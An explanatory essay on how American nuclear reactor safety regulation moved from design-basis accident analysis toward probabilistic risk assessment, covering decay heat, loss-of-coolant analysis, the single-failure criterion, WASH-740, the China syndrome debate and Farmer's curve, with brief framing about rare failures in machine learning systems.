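# From design-basis accidents to probabilistic risk assessment in nuclear safety, and what the change teaches about learned automated systems

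## How a reactor accident happens and two ways to analyze it

Nuclear safety analysis is the study of how a nuclear reactor could fail and what would follow, and it has two main methods. In deterministic analysis, engineers assume a particular accident and check that the plant would withstand it. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), they estimate how often accidents of every kind would occur and how much harm each would do. American regulators relied on the deterministic method when commercial reactors first appeared in the 1950s. They began using PRA after a 1975 federal study known as WASH-1400 applied it to whole plants for the first time, and they now use both methods. Severe reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to learn their frequency by counting alone. People who build machine learning systems, whose behavior comes mainly from training on data and not from written rules, have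 a similar difficulty with rare failures.

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to manage atomic energy for military and civilian purposes. The AEC was the first American regulator of nuclear power, but it also promoted nuclear power. Congress abolished the agency in 1974 because those duties conflicted (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has regulated civilian reactors since January 1975, and the AEC's other work passed to an agency that is now part of the Department of Energy.

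### Heat after shutdown

A power reactor makes heat by fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by neutrons. Each split frees more neutrons, which split more nuclei, so the reaction sustains itself. The uranium sits inside thin metal tubes called cladding, usually made of a zirconium alloy, which keep the radioactive products of fission out of the surrounding water. The filled tubes are called fuel rods, and bundles of them make up the core. The core sits in the reactor vessel, a thick steel pot. Water flows through the vessel and carries the heat away to make steam for the turbines. The containment, a gas-tight structure of steel or reinforced concrete, surrounds the vessel and its piping to hold in whatever escapes from them.

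Operators can stop fission within seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons, but the radioactive products of past fissions continue to decay and heat the fuel. According to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, this heat is roughly 7 percent of the reactor's previous power at the moment of shutdown, about 2 percent within the first hour and 1 percent within the first day, though the exact share depends on how long and at what power the reactor had been running. A reactor that had been producing 1,000 megawatts of heat would still give off 70 megawatts just after shutdown and 10 megawatts a day later. Ten megawatts can boil off some 16 tonnes of water an hour. After the first day the decline slows, and the heat stays significant for weeks.

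A reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down. If the cooling stops, the remaining water boils away and exposes the top of the core. The fuel heats up until its cladding fails and the fuel itself begins to melt. Molten fuel can then melt through the bottom of the vessel, leaving the containment as the only barrier.

The best-known way to lose cooling is a leak. In a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), water escapes through a breach faster than the plant's normal systems can replace it. The breach may be a break in a small pipe, a valve stuck open, or the complete rupture of the largest pipe in the cooling circuit. Plants therefore have an emergency core cooling system (ECCS), a set of pumps, tanks and valves that puts water back on the core after a LOCA. The pumps need electricity, which comes from the grid or, if the grid fails, from diesel generators on the site. A plant that loses both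 supplies can lose cooling without a leak. The core can also be damaged, though this is less likely, if the shutdown system fails to stop fission when some other disturbance makes a shutdown necessary.

Two accidents that melt the core equally may do very different amounts of harm to people outside the plant, depending largely on the containment. Designers size it for the pressures and temperatures of the accidents on the regulator's list, plus safety factors. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* predicts that containments would fail only at levels significantly above those. Radioactive material can also bypass the containment. In a pressurized-water reactor, one of the two common American types, thin tubes separate the reactor's own water from the water that becomes steam for the turbines. If a tube bursts, contaminated water crosses to the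 steam side, where relief valves can release it into the outside air. The harm also depends on when the containment fails. The NRC counts a failure as early if it happens before people within a mile of the site boundary can evacuate.

Engineers call this arrangement of cladding, vessel, emergency cooling, containment and evacuation plans defense in depth. The layers are independent, so safety does not depend on any one of them.

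### Two questions about the same plant

Deterministic analysis tests whether a plant survives a given accident within limits. The accident is a design-basis accident, which the NRC's *Full-Text Glossary* defines as a postulated accident that a facility must withstand without losing the equipment needed for public safety. For a LOCA, an engineer assumes that the pipe has broken, calculates how hot the cladding becomes after the ECCS starts, and compares the peak temperature with a fixed limit (the acceptance criterion). The assumptions are conservative, meaning that the engineer chooses them to make the calculated outcome worse than the expected one. One of them is that a component fails just when the plant needs it (the single-failure criterion). The result is a pass or a fail, with some margin, and does not depend on how often pipes break.

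Probability does play a part in drawing up the list of accidents. For example, Bartel writes that the AEC considered a loss of grid power credible and required designers to deal with it, but considered a meteor strike possible but not credible. That is a judgment about probability, although nobody attached a number to it. In describing the deterministic approach, the NRC acknowledges "implied, but unquantified, elements of probability" in the choice of accidents.

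PRA instead estimates which accidents can happen, how often, and how bad they would be. An analyst begins with an initiating event, such as a pipe break or a loss of power, traces each combination of working and failed safety systems to its outcome, and estimates how often each combination would occur. These estimates are meant to be realistic. Pessimistic assumptions are useful for showing that a single design is good enough, but an analyst who is pessimistic about pipes and realistic about pumps will rank the dangers in the wrong order.

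Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core after a given pipe break. The deterministic analyst assumes the pipe breaks and one pump fails, finds that the other pump keeps the cladding below its limit, and passes the design. The probabilistic analyst wants to know how often such a pipe breaks and how often both pumps would then fail together. Failure of both pumps lies outside the design basis, and the deterministic result gives no information about it. Most of the effort in a PRA goes into such cases, since the plant's designers have already provided for the design-basis accidents.

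### Risk as a set of scenarios

A probabilistic analysis needs a definition of risk, and the one in general use comes from two engineers. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis consists of the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

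R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For reactors, the likelihood is usually a frequency. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) still cites this formulation in describing risk by the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios.

A small table with invented figures shows how it works. The notation 10⁻⁴ means one in 10,000, 10⁻⁵ one in 100,000, and so on.

| Scenario | Frequency per reactor-year | People harmed | Frequency of at least this much harm |
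|---|---|---|---|
| Core melts, containment leaks slightly | 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Core melts, containment fails late | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Core melts, containment fails early | 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ |

The last column adds the frequencies from the bottom row upward. Plotting these sums against the number of people harmed gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. They objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it reduces the curve to a single average. In the table, late and early containment failure each contribute 10⁻³ people harmed per reactor-year to that average. But one harms a hundred people and the other ten thousand, and a society might reasonably spend more to prevent the larger accident.

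The unit in the second column needs some care. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. If the frequency of core damage is 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and a country runs 100 reactors, then

10⁻⁴ per reactor-year × 100 reactors = 10⁻² per year,

or one event expected per century. "Expected" refers to a long-run average and not to a schedule. If the reactors have accidents independently and at a constant rate, there is about a 37 percent chance that a given century passes with none, and about a 26 percent chance that it brings two or more. The figure that analysts quote most often in this unit is the core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year. It is the sum of the frequencies of all the scenarios that end in a damaged core, here about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and it carries no information about what happens beyond the containment wall.

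Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished frequency from probability. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, which can in principle be measured, and "probability" for a degree of belief. An analyst might think that a plant's core damage frequency is most likely near 10⁻⁴ and still give some probability to 10⁻³ and some to 10⁻⁵. They therefore held that a full statement of risk needs more than one risk curve. It needs a family of curves showing how unsure the analyst is about each frequency. A reader given only the figure 10⁻⁴ can't tell whether it rests on thousands of recorded pump tests or on a guess.

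Their definition has a weakness that critics of WASH-1400 had already found. No list of scenarios is ever complete, and the accident that matters may be one that nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this but didn't agree that reactors should therefore not be built, because any alternative has unlisted scenarios too. Their reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that the gap is equally large for every alternative. People have to imagine fewer of the scenarios for a technology with a century of recorded accidents than for a new one. Kaplan and Garrick also suggested adding a category for everything not on the list and estimating its probability from the available evidence, including the fact that no such accident has happened yet.

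That evidence is weak in a young industry. If unlisted accidents occurred at a rate of 10⁻³ per reactor-year, about nine times the total in the table, there would be a 37 percent chance of seeing none in the first 1,000 reactor-years. Analysts call the possibility that the list omits some accidents the problem of completeness.

### Redundancy and common-cause failure

Redundancy means providing more equipment than the task requires, so that a spare can take over. A plant that needs one diesel generator in an emergency may have two. How much safety the second one adds depends on whether their failures are independent, meaning that one failure does not make the other more likely. An analyst may multiply the two failure probabilities only if they are. If each generator fails on one demand in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail on one demand in 10,000.

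A common-cause failure happens when one cause makes several components fail. In Bartel's example, two pumps fail because workers maintained both incorrectly. The NRC lists several possible common causes for diesel generators, including bad fuel oil, which can prevent two generators from starting. The same cause can also produce different symptoms, as when a plugged radiator keeps one generator from starting and makes the other break down while running.

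Even a small share of common causes makes the multiplied estimate much too low. Suppose one in twenty of each generator's failures comes from a cause that disables every generator on the site. Such causes then disable both generators on 5 demands in 10,000. With the independent failures added, the pair fails on about 6 demands in 10,000, six times the earlier estimate. A third generator of the same kind would lower the independent estimate to one in a million, but the real figure would stay near 5 in 10,000 because the third machine burns the same fuel. Buying a different kind of machine, or keeping its fuel and maintenance crew separate, would help more than buying another copy. In its work on inspection findings, the NRC has found that a greater potential for common-cause failure often accounts for a substantial part of the risk from a deficiency at a plant.

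### Why regulators kept both methods

American regulators added PRA to the existing deterministic requirements, and a plant must still withstand its design-basis accidents whatever its estimated core damage frequency. One reason is that PRA itself depends on deterministic analysis. Analysts building a PRA model have to specify what counts as success, for instance whether one pump is enough to cool the core after a certain break, and only a deterministic calculation of flows and temperatures can settle that. The other reason is that regulators are cautious about PRA's estimates. The NRC distinguishes "risk-based" decisions, which rest on PRA results alone, from "risk-informed" ones, which weigh those results together with other engineering considerations. It does not endorse a purely risk-based approach, citing uncertainties in PRA such as completeness.

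## The design-basis accident method, 1950 to 1974

The AEC's advisers asked for the probability of a reactor disaster before they settled for analyzing a postulated accident. In 1947 the agency formed the Reactor Safeguards Committee, a group of outside experts led by the physicist Edward Teller, to review reactor designs. Its members worried most about the reactors at Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium for weapons and had developed unexpected safety problems. Thomas Wellock (2021), the NRC's historian, recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that in 1950 the committee noted how common probabilistic estimates were in other technologies. The members wrote that they would stop worrying if someone could show that the chance of a reactor disaster was one in a million.

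General Electric (GE), the contractor that ran Hanford, could not supply that figure. In 1953 its statistics director proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each and combining the results. Bartel reports that within eight months GE concluded it could not get realistic numbers this way. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and its failure records did not suit the statistical method. Neither the statisticians nor the engineers understood both reactors and statistics. Better records would not have been enough either. Showing with 95 percent confidence that accidents happen less than once per million reactor-years would take about three million reactor-years without an accident, and in 1950 the country had only a handful of reactors.

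The committee's other safeguard was distance. It proposed that nobody should live within a radius R of a reactor, where

R (miles) = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts).

Under the committee's formula, a 250-megawatt Hanford reactor needed an exclusion radius of 5 miles. A plant producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, a common size by the 1970s, would have needed 17 miles. The committee defended the formula as a response to ignorance, but it soon proved unworkable even at Hanford, a very large and isolated site, where some of the exclusion zones extended past the site boundary.

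### The maximum credible accident

Because the statistics were missing, regulators postulated the worst accident they considered believable, the "maximum credible accident", and required the applicant to show that the plant would survive it. Engineers could do this without having seen an accident, because the flow of heat, the pressure of steam and the spread of gas in the wind follow known physics. Such an event was later called a design-basis accident. The maximum varied with the type of reactor, as Mounfield notes in a study of nuclear siting, and the older phrase stayed in common use until the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

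The AEC first applied the idea to choosing sites. According to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, an online history of reactor safety, the AEC official Clifford Beck outlined siting criteria with numerical limits and assumed that the containment building would hold. The draft that followed included a sample calculation in four parts: the limiting accident, the radioactive material it releases, how the weather spreads that material, and the effect on people.

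The AEC made this approach a rule in April 1962, as Part 100 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 100). Under the section *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012), an applicant assumes a release of radioactive material from the core at least as dangerous as that from any credible accident. According to a footnote, regulators have generally taken this to mean a substantial meltdown. The applicant then uses the containment's expected leak rate and the local weather to draw two boundaries. A person standing on the edge of the exclusion area for the first two hours must not receive more than 25 rem to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid from radioactive iodine. The same limits apply to a person who stays on the outer edge of a larger "low population zone" for the whole passage of the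 cloud. The nearest population center must be at least one and one-third times as far from the reactor as that outer edge.

The rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for biological harm, and 25 rem equals 250 millisieverts. The AEC took the whole-body figure from a recommendation that radiation workers could receive that dose once in a lifetime, in an emergency, without its counting against their exposure record. It used both numbers as reference values for judging sites against accidents of "exceedingly low probability", and denied that either was an acceptable dose for the public. The sample calculation that accompanied the rule gave distances "roughly reflecting current siting practices", which the AEC already accepted. The rule made existing judgment consistent and open to checking, but it did not independently prove that the distances were safe.

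Part 100 allowed a plant to rely on a strong containment instead of miles of empty land. A containment that leaks 0.1 percent of its contents a day releases about one part in 12,000 during the first two hours, so a plant can meet the dose limits even with a melted core inside. The calculation no longer applies if the containment breaks open, a possibility that was sharply debated in 1966.

### How an analyst carries out the method

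By the early 1970s, design-basis analysis followed a set order. The analyst first grouped possible disturbances by how they threatened the fuel, then chose the most severe credible one in each group to represent the rest. Bartel's examples, from the NRC's later guide for its reviewers, include a major rupture of the reactor's own cooling circuit, a major rupture on the steam side, the ejection of a control rod and the stoppage of a main pump. A pipe rupture and a rod ejection cannot represent each other because the rupture removes water, whereas the ejection adds power.

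The analyst then makes the accident more severe by assuming that the grid fails and so does the single component whose loss would make the outcome worst. If that component is a diesel generator, every pump that depends on it is also unavailable.

The analyst counts only qualified equipment toward the plant's defense. This is equipment that the owner has designed, built and tested to safety standards, so that it should work in the heat, steam and shaking of the accident. A plant has many other pumps that could put water into the reactor, and operators would use them in a real emergency. The analyst leaves them out because nobody has shown that they would still be running.

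Finally, the analyst runs conservative models and compares the results with the acceptance criteria. If a result exceeds its limit, the owner must change the design or run the reactor at lower power.

### The spread of the single-failure criterion

The single-failure criterion began as a rule for a few systems. In November 1965 the AEC issued a draft of its General Design Criteria, principles that every power reactor should meet. Wellock counts about two dozen criteria in that draft, with single-failure requirements only for the protection system, which detects trouble and triggers a shutdown, and for control rod malfunctions. The AEC's *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR 50* (1967) records that 22 individuals and organizations sent comments, among them reactor manufacturers, national laboratories and the governor of New Jersey. None objected to having such criteria, and an industry association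 submitted a complete rewrite.

The revised draft of June 1967 had 70 criteria. One defined a single failure, and others extended the single-failure requirement to electric power, the removal of decay heat, and the cooling of the core and the containment. The 1966 debate had raised doubts about whether a containment could hold a melted core, so safety now depended more on the pumps and valves that kept the core from melting. The AEC described the draft as a clearer statement of existing requirements, with nothing added. That description is hard to reconcile with Wellock's account, unless the staff had already been asking for the extra equipment plant by plant. The AEC did write that the 1965 criteria were largely principles its staff had used in earlier reviews.

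The final version, which the AEC adopted in 1971, requires the ECCS to work if either the grid or the plant's own power supply is lost, even with a single failure in addition. The definition of a single failure includes multiple failures that result from one occurrence. In principle, this covers some common causes, but only if the analyst recognizes them.

A regulator can apply the single-failure criterion to a drawing by removing each component in turn and checking whether the system still does its job. The test is the same for a valve that sticks once in a hundred demands and one that sticks once in a hundred thousand, so the regulator needs no failure records and gives no credit for reliability.

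### A large-break LOCA, step by step

The accident that most shaped American plants was a complete break in the largest pipe of the cooling circuit, with water escaping from both open ends. The AEC's *Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems for Light Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Reactors* (1974) contains both section 50.46 of Title 10, the rule for analyzing this accident, and Appendix K, which prescribes the models. The steps below are for a pressurized-water reactor.

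The analysis starts with the reactor in an unfavorable state. The analyst assumes that it has been running continuously at 102 percent of its licensed power, to allow for instrument error, with the heat concentrated in the hottest part of the core as much as the license allows. The fuel is at the age that gives the highest cladding temperature. The analyst also assumes that decay heat from fission products is 1.2 times the standard value for a reactor that has run indefinitely. In a plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, decay heat at the moment of shutdown would be 7 percent of that, or 210 megawatts. The 1.02 and 1.2 multipliers alone raise it to about 257 megawatts.

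In the first half-minute or so, a phase engineers call blowdown, the high-pressure water flashes into steam and rushes out of the break. The flow out of a real break is uncertain, so the analyst repeats the calculation with at least three values, between 0.6 and 1.0, of a coefficient that scales the outflow. If the lowest value gives the hottest cladding, the analyst must try still lower values until the cladding temperature has passed its maximum. Meanwhile, heat stored in the fuel pellets moves outward into the cladding, and a layer of steam begins to insulate the metal. Once this layer forms at some point on a rod, the analyst may not assume that efficient boiling returns there during blowdown, even if the calculated conditions seem to justify it.

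As the pressure falls, emergency water begins to flow in from tanks pressurized with gas. The escaping steam may sweep this water around the vessel and out through the break before it reaches the core. For a break in the pipe that brings water to the vessel, the analyst therefore does not count any water injected before this bypass ends.

Water then refills the bottom of the vessel and rises through the core. If it rises by less than an inch per second, the analyst assumes that steam alone cools the rods above it. The analyst also assumes that the main pumps have jammed and obstruct the escaping steam, if that makes the cladding hotter. The assumed containment pressure must be on the low side, because less dense steam is harder to push out of the circuit and slows the rising water. Whether an assumption is conservative depends on the result being calculated, so an engineer who checks the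 strength of the containment assumes a high pressure, which is the danger there.

Hot zirconium takes oxygen from steam. The reaction releases heat and hydrogen and makes the metal brittle. The analyst calculates it with a prescribed equation and assumes the steam never runs short. If the cladding swells and bursts, the analyst also includes the reaction on its inner surface, for at least an inch and a half on either side of the hole. Once the core is under water again in the calculation, the analyst compares the results with five limits.

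| Calculated result | Limit in 10 CFR 50.46 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Peak cladding temperature | 2,200°F (about 1,204°C) | Rapid oxidation and brittle cladding |
| Cladding oxidation | 17 percent of the original thickness at any point | Tubes that shatter when cold water returns |
| Hydrogen | 1 percent of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted | Fire or explosion in the containment |
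| Core geometry | Any change leaves the core coolable | Blocked paths for water |
| Long-term cooling | Temperature stays acceptably low and decay heat keeps being removed | Overheating later on |

All five limits were still in force in July 2026, according to *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its rules. The limits on temperature and oxidation help keep the core in a shape that water can flow through. The rule sets no numerical limit for core geometry or long-term cooling, so someone has to judge whether the plant meets those two requirements.

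### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

These limits resulted from a long public dispute. The AEC had issued interim criteria in June 1971, effective immediately. Experience with emergency cooling was limited, and tests on a small model reactor had suggested that the emergency water might run straight out through the broken pipe. A larger test reactor in Idaho, planned since the early 1960s, was years behind schedule. In a January 1972 letter, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (the successor to Teller's committee) wrote that each plant needed its own review under the interim criteria.

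Opponents of individual plants had raised doubts about emergency cooling in the plants' licensing cases. The AEC moved the dispute into one national hearing, which opened on January 27, 1972. The main participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers, a group of utilities, and a coalition of about 60 organizations and individuals called the Consolidated National Intervenors. The hearing took 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. It went badly for the AEC. Wellock writes that opponents accused the agency of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position, and that even members of Congress's atomic energy committee said they wanted to break up the agency.

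The commissioners issued a 140-page opinion on December 28, 1973. They lowered the temperature limit from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and added the limit on oxidation. Analysts now had to allow for cladding that swells and bursts, and for gaps between pellet and cladding that widen and trap heat in the fuel. Most of the other changes replaced broad pessimistic assumptions with more detailed calculations where new experiments supported them. Owners of operating plants had six months to submit a new analysis, and then had to run their reactors within both the old restrictions and any new ones the analysis required.

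The AEC also listed reasons to expect a real accident to be milder than the calculated one. It thought more heat would leave the fuel during blowdown than the models allowed, probably enough to lower the fuel's stored energy by the equivalent of several hundred degrees Fahrenheit. But it acknowledged that nobody had an accepted way to calculate that heat transfer more accurately, so the size of the margin was a matter of judgment.

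In 1973 critics also went to court to stop 20 plants that the AEC had licensed under the interim criteria. According to ELR's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of 20 Nuclear Power Plants*, they believed the criteria rested on incomplete and unverified information. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in May 1975. It held that the AEC's refusal to shut the plants down or reduce their power was neither arbitrary nor in conflict with its own regulations, according to ELR's *Nader v. NRC* (1975). The ruling established that the agency could lawfully rely on the criteria but left open whether the cooling systems would work.

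### What regulators gained from the method

The method gave regulators something they could check. A reviewer can repeat a calculation, and an opponent can challenge a particular equation or demand the experiment behind it, as the intervenors did for much of two years. When an expert simply says that an accident is extremely unlikely, the only answer may be another expert who disagrees. Under the current rule, an owner who finds an error that changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F must report it within 30 days. If a plant's calculated peak is 2,050°F and correcting an error raises it by 60°F, the plant still passes, but the NRC learns of the error and the smaller margin.

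The design-basis method was also enforceable. A license can limit power or require two working diesel generators, and an inspector can check whether the owner complies. A requirement that core damage occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years cannot be checked this directly at a single plant, because a plant with a much higher rate might still run for its whole life without an accident.

The requirements were also stable enough to design against. In July 2026 the eCFR still contained the 1962 dose limits, in its siting rule, and the 1974 temperature limit. *Safety criteria for design-basis accidents*, part of a new 2026 licensing rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, also uses 25 rem but measures dose differently. Stability can also preserve obsolete limits. In 2022 a petitioner, Ralph Meyer, asked the NRC to drop the temperature and oxidation limits altogether.

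The design-basis method's greatest advantage was that it required no failure data, which let the AEC license dozens of plants before anyone could credibly estimate the failure rate of a whole reactor. The pumps, tanks and thick containments that the AEC required for one improbable pipe break were also available for other accidents.

### When surviving the worst case is enough

The method rests on an inference: a plant that survives the bounding accident will also survive every lesser accident of the same kind. Let A be a group of accidents, such as all the pipe breaks on the regulator's list, and let a\* be the one that the analyst chose as the worst. Write f(a) for the cladding temperature that accident a would really produce, F(a\*) for the temperature that the analyst calculates, and L for the limit. The argument is then

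f(a) ≤ f(a\*) ≤ F(a\*) ≤ L, for every accident a in A.

A reviewer can read the last inequality directly off the analysis. The other two need support from physics and experiment.

The first inequality holds only if a\* is the worst member of the group, which need not be the biggest. After a small break, the reactor can stay at high pressure for a long time, and pumps designed to refill an empty vessel at low pressure cannot force water in. The AEC therefore required calculations for many break sizes and locations. A limited number of calculations can cover the whole range only if results change gradually with break size, because an abrupt change between two calculated sizes would go unnoticed. The chosen accident must also be the worst for the limit in question, since the break that gives the hottest cladding may not give the most hydrogen.

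The second inequality holds if the model errs on the safe side. Later evidence mostly favored the AEC. Research after 1974 greatly improved engineers' understanding of these accidents, and in 1988 the NRC began to allow realistic models, provided that the analyst estimates the uncertainty and shows a high probability of staying within the limits. This made probability part of the acceptance test, though not of the choice of accident. But some of the assumptions thought to be safe were not. The 1974 rule approved a formula, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, for calculating how well steam and water cool a hot rod. The eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* now bars newer models from using it under conditions where it predicts too much cooling. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) reported that research had found new ways for cladding to become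 brittle in a LOCA. The limit L might therefore not protect the fuel even if the calculated temperature was right.

The whole chain applies only to accidents in A. The 1974 rule defined a LOCA as a pipe break, which is narrower than the ordinary meaning because it excludes a valve stuck open. Regulators could list a stuck-open valve as a separate event, but the pipe-break analysis did not automatically cover it. The analysis also did not cover a pipe break followed by two independent equipment failures.

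## Why a fixed list of accidents came to seem insufficient, 1957 to 1973

In 1957, five years before it made design-basis analysis a rule, the AEC published a study of an accident far outside the design basis. Congress was then preparing the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the nuclear industry's liability for an accident and committed federal money to compensating victims. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, wanted to know how large the damage could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory made the estimate, which the AEC published as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740.

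The Brookhaven scientists assumed that a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat suddenly lost its cooling water and that the ECCS and the containment both failed. Such an accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The AEC polled experts on how likely this was. Wellock reports that it settled on about one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would. Bartel writes that some experts refused to give a number because doing so would support the idea that one could be found.

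### The unpublished update

In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for a new edition. One member expected better results because newer plants had better containments and safety systems. But the plants were also larger. According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), an official history of nuclear regulation, the Brookhaven team now considered a plant generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity, with about six times the heat output of the reactor considered in 1957. The team's leader, Kenneth Downes, defined the worst accident as the most pessimistic one "that cannot be shown false", so he could not count on an emergency system unless someone proved that it would work. The estimates rose to 45,000 deaths, $17 billion in damage and contamination over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

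AEC officials looked for a way to soften these figures. David Okrent, who represented the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in the discussions, complained that his colleagues seemed to "secretly hope some other group will supply optimistic probabilities". The AEC then hired Planning Research Corporation to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Using about 1,500 reactor-years of American experience, its analysts concluded with 95 percent confidence that the probability was at most one in 500 per reactor-year.

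The same figure follows from a standard calculation. If catastrophes occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in 1,500 reactor-years is e^(−1,500λ). Setting that chance at 5 percent gives

λ = 3.0 / 1,500 = 1/500 per reactor-year.

The result is an upper limit, and it is high because the record was short. The analysts believed the true rate was lower but had no data to show it. A rate of one in 500 per reactor per year would have meant two catastrophes a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors.

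Another estimate, based on expert judgment, some failure data and diagrams of the safety systems, put the probability of an accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. The higher figure means that a reactor would average one accident every 100 million years. The lower figure means one accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. Wellock writes that the regulatory staff considered these estimates useless. According to Bartel, the AEC understood that much of the error came from the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures.

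The low figures did not reflect the plants' record of minor incidents. Clifford Beck, who was in charge of the update, noted in a draft that there had been hundreds in the previous seven years. In several of them, cracks or corrosion in vessels, pipes, valves or control rods could have led to a serious accident. These precursors, as analysts now call them, were too few and too varied to show how often catastrophes would occur, but they made it hard to believe that a catastrophe was billions of years away.

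The AEC did not publish the update. It needed a large damage estimate to persuade Congress to extend Price-Anderson, but the same estimate would help opponents of nuclear power. Commissioner John Palfrey saw a contradiction in the agency's position that the risk was small enough to impose on large populations but too large for reactor manufacturers to bear. In a two-page letter to the Joint Committee in June 1965, the AEC acknowledged that the damage could be substantially greater than the 1957 estimate but gave no figures. Walker calls the decision "inept as well as ill-advised", because people outside the agency already knew about the study. One of them, an opponent of a California plant, accused the AEC in *The Nation* that October of suppressing it.

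### The China syndrome

WASH-740 had assumed that the containment would fail, but regulators reviewing actual plants treated it as a barrier that would hold even if the core melted. The Advisory Committee began to question this in 1965, when it warned that a ruptured reactor vessel might throw fragments through the containment wall. In the summer of 1966, while reviewing a third reactor at Dresden, Illinois, and a second at Indian Point, New York, it asked whether molten fuel could also breach the containment.

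The new Indian Point reactor would be three times as large as the existing one. A larger core gives off more decay heat, but manufacturers had not enlarged containments in proportion. The committee thought that molten fuel might burn through the vessel and then through the concrete floor beneath it. The fuel might also cause a steam explosion if it touched water, or release substances that would explode chemically. Engineers joked that the fuel would melt all the way to China, and the problem became known as the China syndrome.

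Neither manufacturer knew how to stop a melted core. GE, which was supplying the Dresden reactor, added another system for flooding the core. Westinghouse proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" under the Indian Point vessel but did not rely on it as a proven safeguard. The committee approved both plants with improved emergency cooling, but it also drafted a letter urging the AEC to seek designs that could withstand a melted core even if that cooling failed. The commissioners asked the committee to hold the letter back while a task force studied the problem.

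The task force, led by William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reported in October 1967. Six of its twelve members came from industry. It concluded that existing emergency cooling systems were reliable enough to prevent a meltdown, but acknowledged that if they failed and much of the core melted, nobody could be certain that the containment would hold. Walker found that Ergen and a minority of his colleagues considered writing a dissent, because they thought many of the conclusions about emergency cooling were judgments rather than established facts.

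The change in the argument for safety can be written as a product:

frequency of a large release = frequency of losing coolant × chance that the ECCS fails × chance that the containment then fails.

Suppose a plant loses coolant once in 10,000 years, the ECCS fails in one such accident out of 100, and the containment fails in one meltdown out of 1,000. A large release then occurs once in a billion years. If a melted core always breaks the containment, a large release occurs once in a million years, a thousand times as often. The public's safety then depends almost entirely on the ECCS, which nobody had tested at full scale.

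Besides extending the single-failure criterion, the AEC relaxed its demands on the containment. Its 1965 draft criteria had required the containment to survive a complete failure of the ECCS, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, later wrote that the industry could no longer call a disaster impossible and had to argue that it was sufficiently improbable. He thought this had made reactor safety probabilistic, although the AEC still had no probability it could defend.

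GE wanted to go further and replace the deterministic method with estimates of reliability. One of its executives, Robert Richards, mocked the AEC's "almost mystical belief" in containment. Beck replied that GE had missed the value of independent lines of defense that differ in kind. His position had the advantage that it didn't require a failure rate for an untested system. But it relied on the barriers being independent, and in the China syndrome scenario, an ECCS failure could also defeat the containment.

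### Farmer's curve

In Britain, the nuclear safety expert F. R. Farmer objected to the design-basis method because he thought the choice of accidents was arbitrary. In 1967 he proposed that analysts consider a whole range of accidents, each with its probability and consequences, and compare them with a single limit.

Farmer drew the limit as a line on a graph. The horizontal axis shows how much iodine-131, a radioactive product of fission, an accident would release, and the vertical axis shows how often the accident would occur. Both axes increase by powers of ten. The line slopes downward, so larger releases must be rarer. An analyst marks each accident as a point, without having to decide whether the accident is "credible". A point below the line is acceptable. If a point lies above it, the designer must make the accident rarer, which moves the point down, or reduce the release, which moves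 it left.

The slope of the line expresses how much worse one large accident is than many small ones. Wellock writes that Farmer bent his curve to be stricter about large accidents because he believed the public minded them more. An engineer who says he or she worked on a British reactor design recalls, in a reader's comment under the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, that the slope was originally −3/2 and that Farmer later changed it to −1. The table compares the two slopes, using an invented starting point of one release of 1,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) per 10,000 years.

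| Release of iodine-131, in curies | Highest allowed frequency per year, slope −1 | Highest allowed frequency per year, slope −3/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
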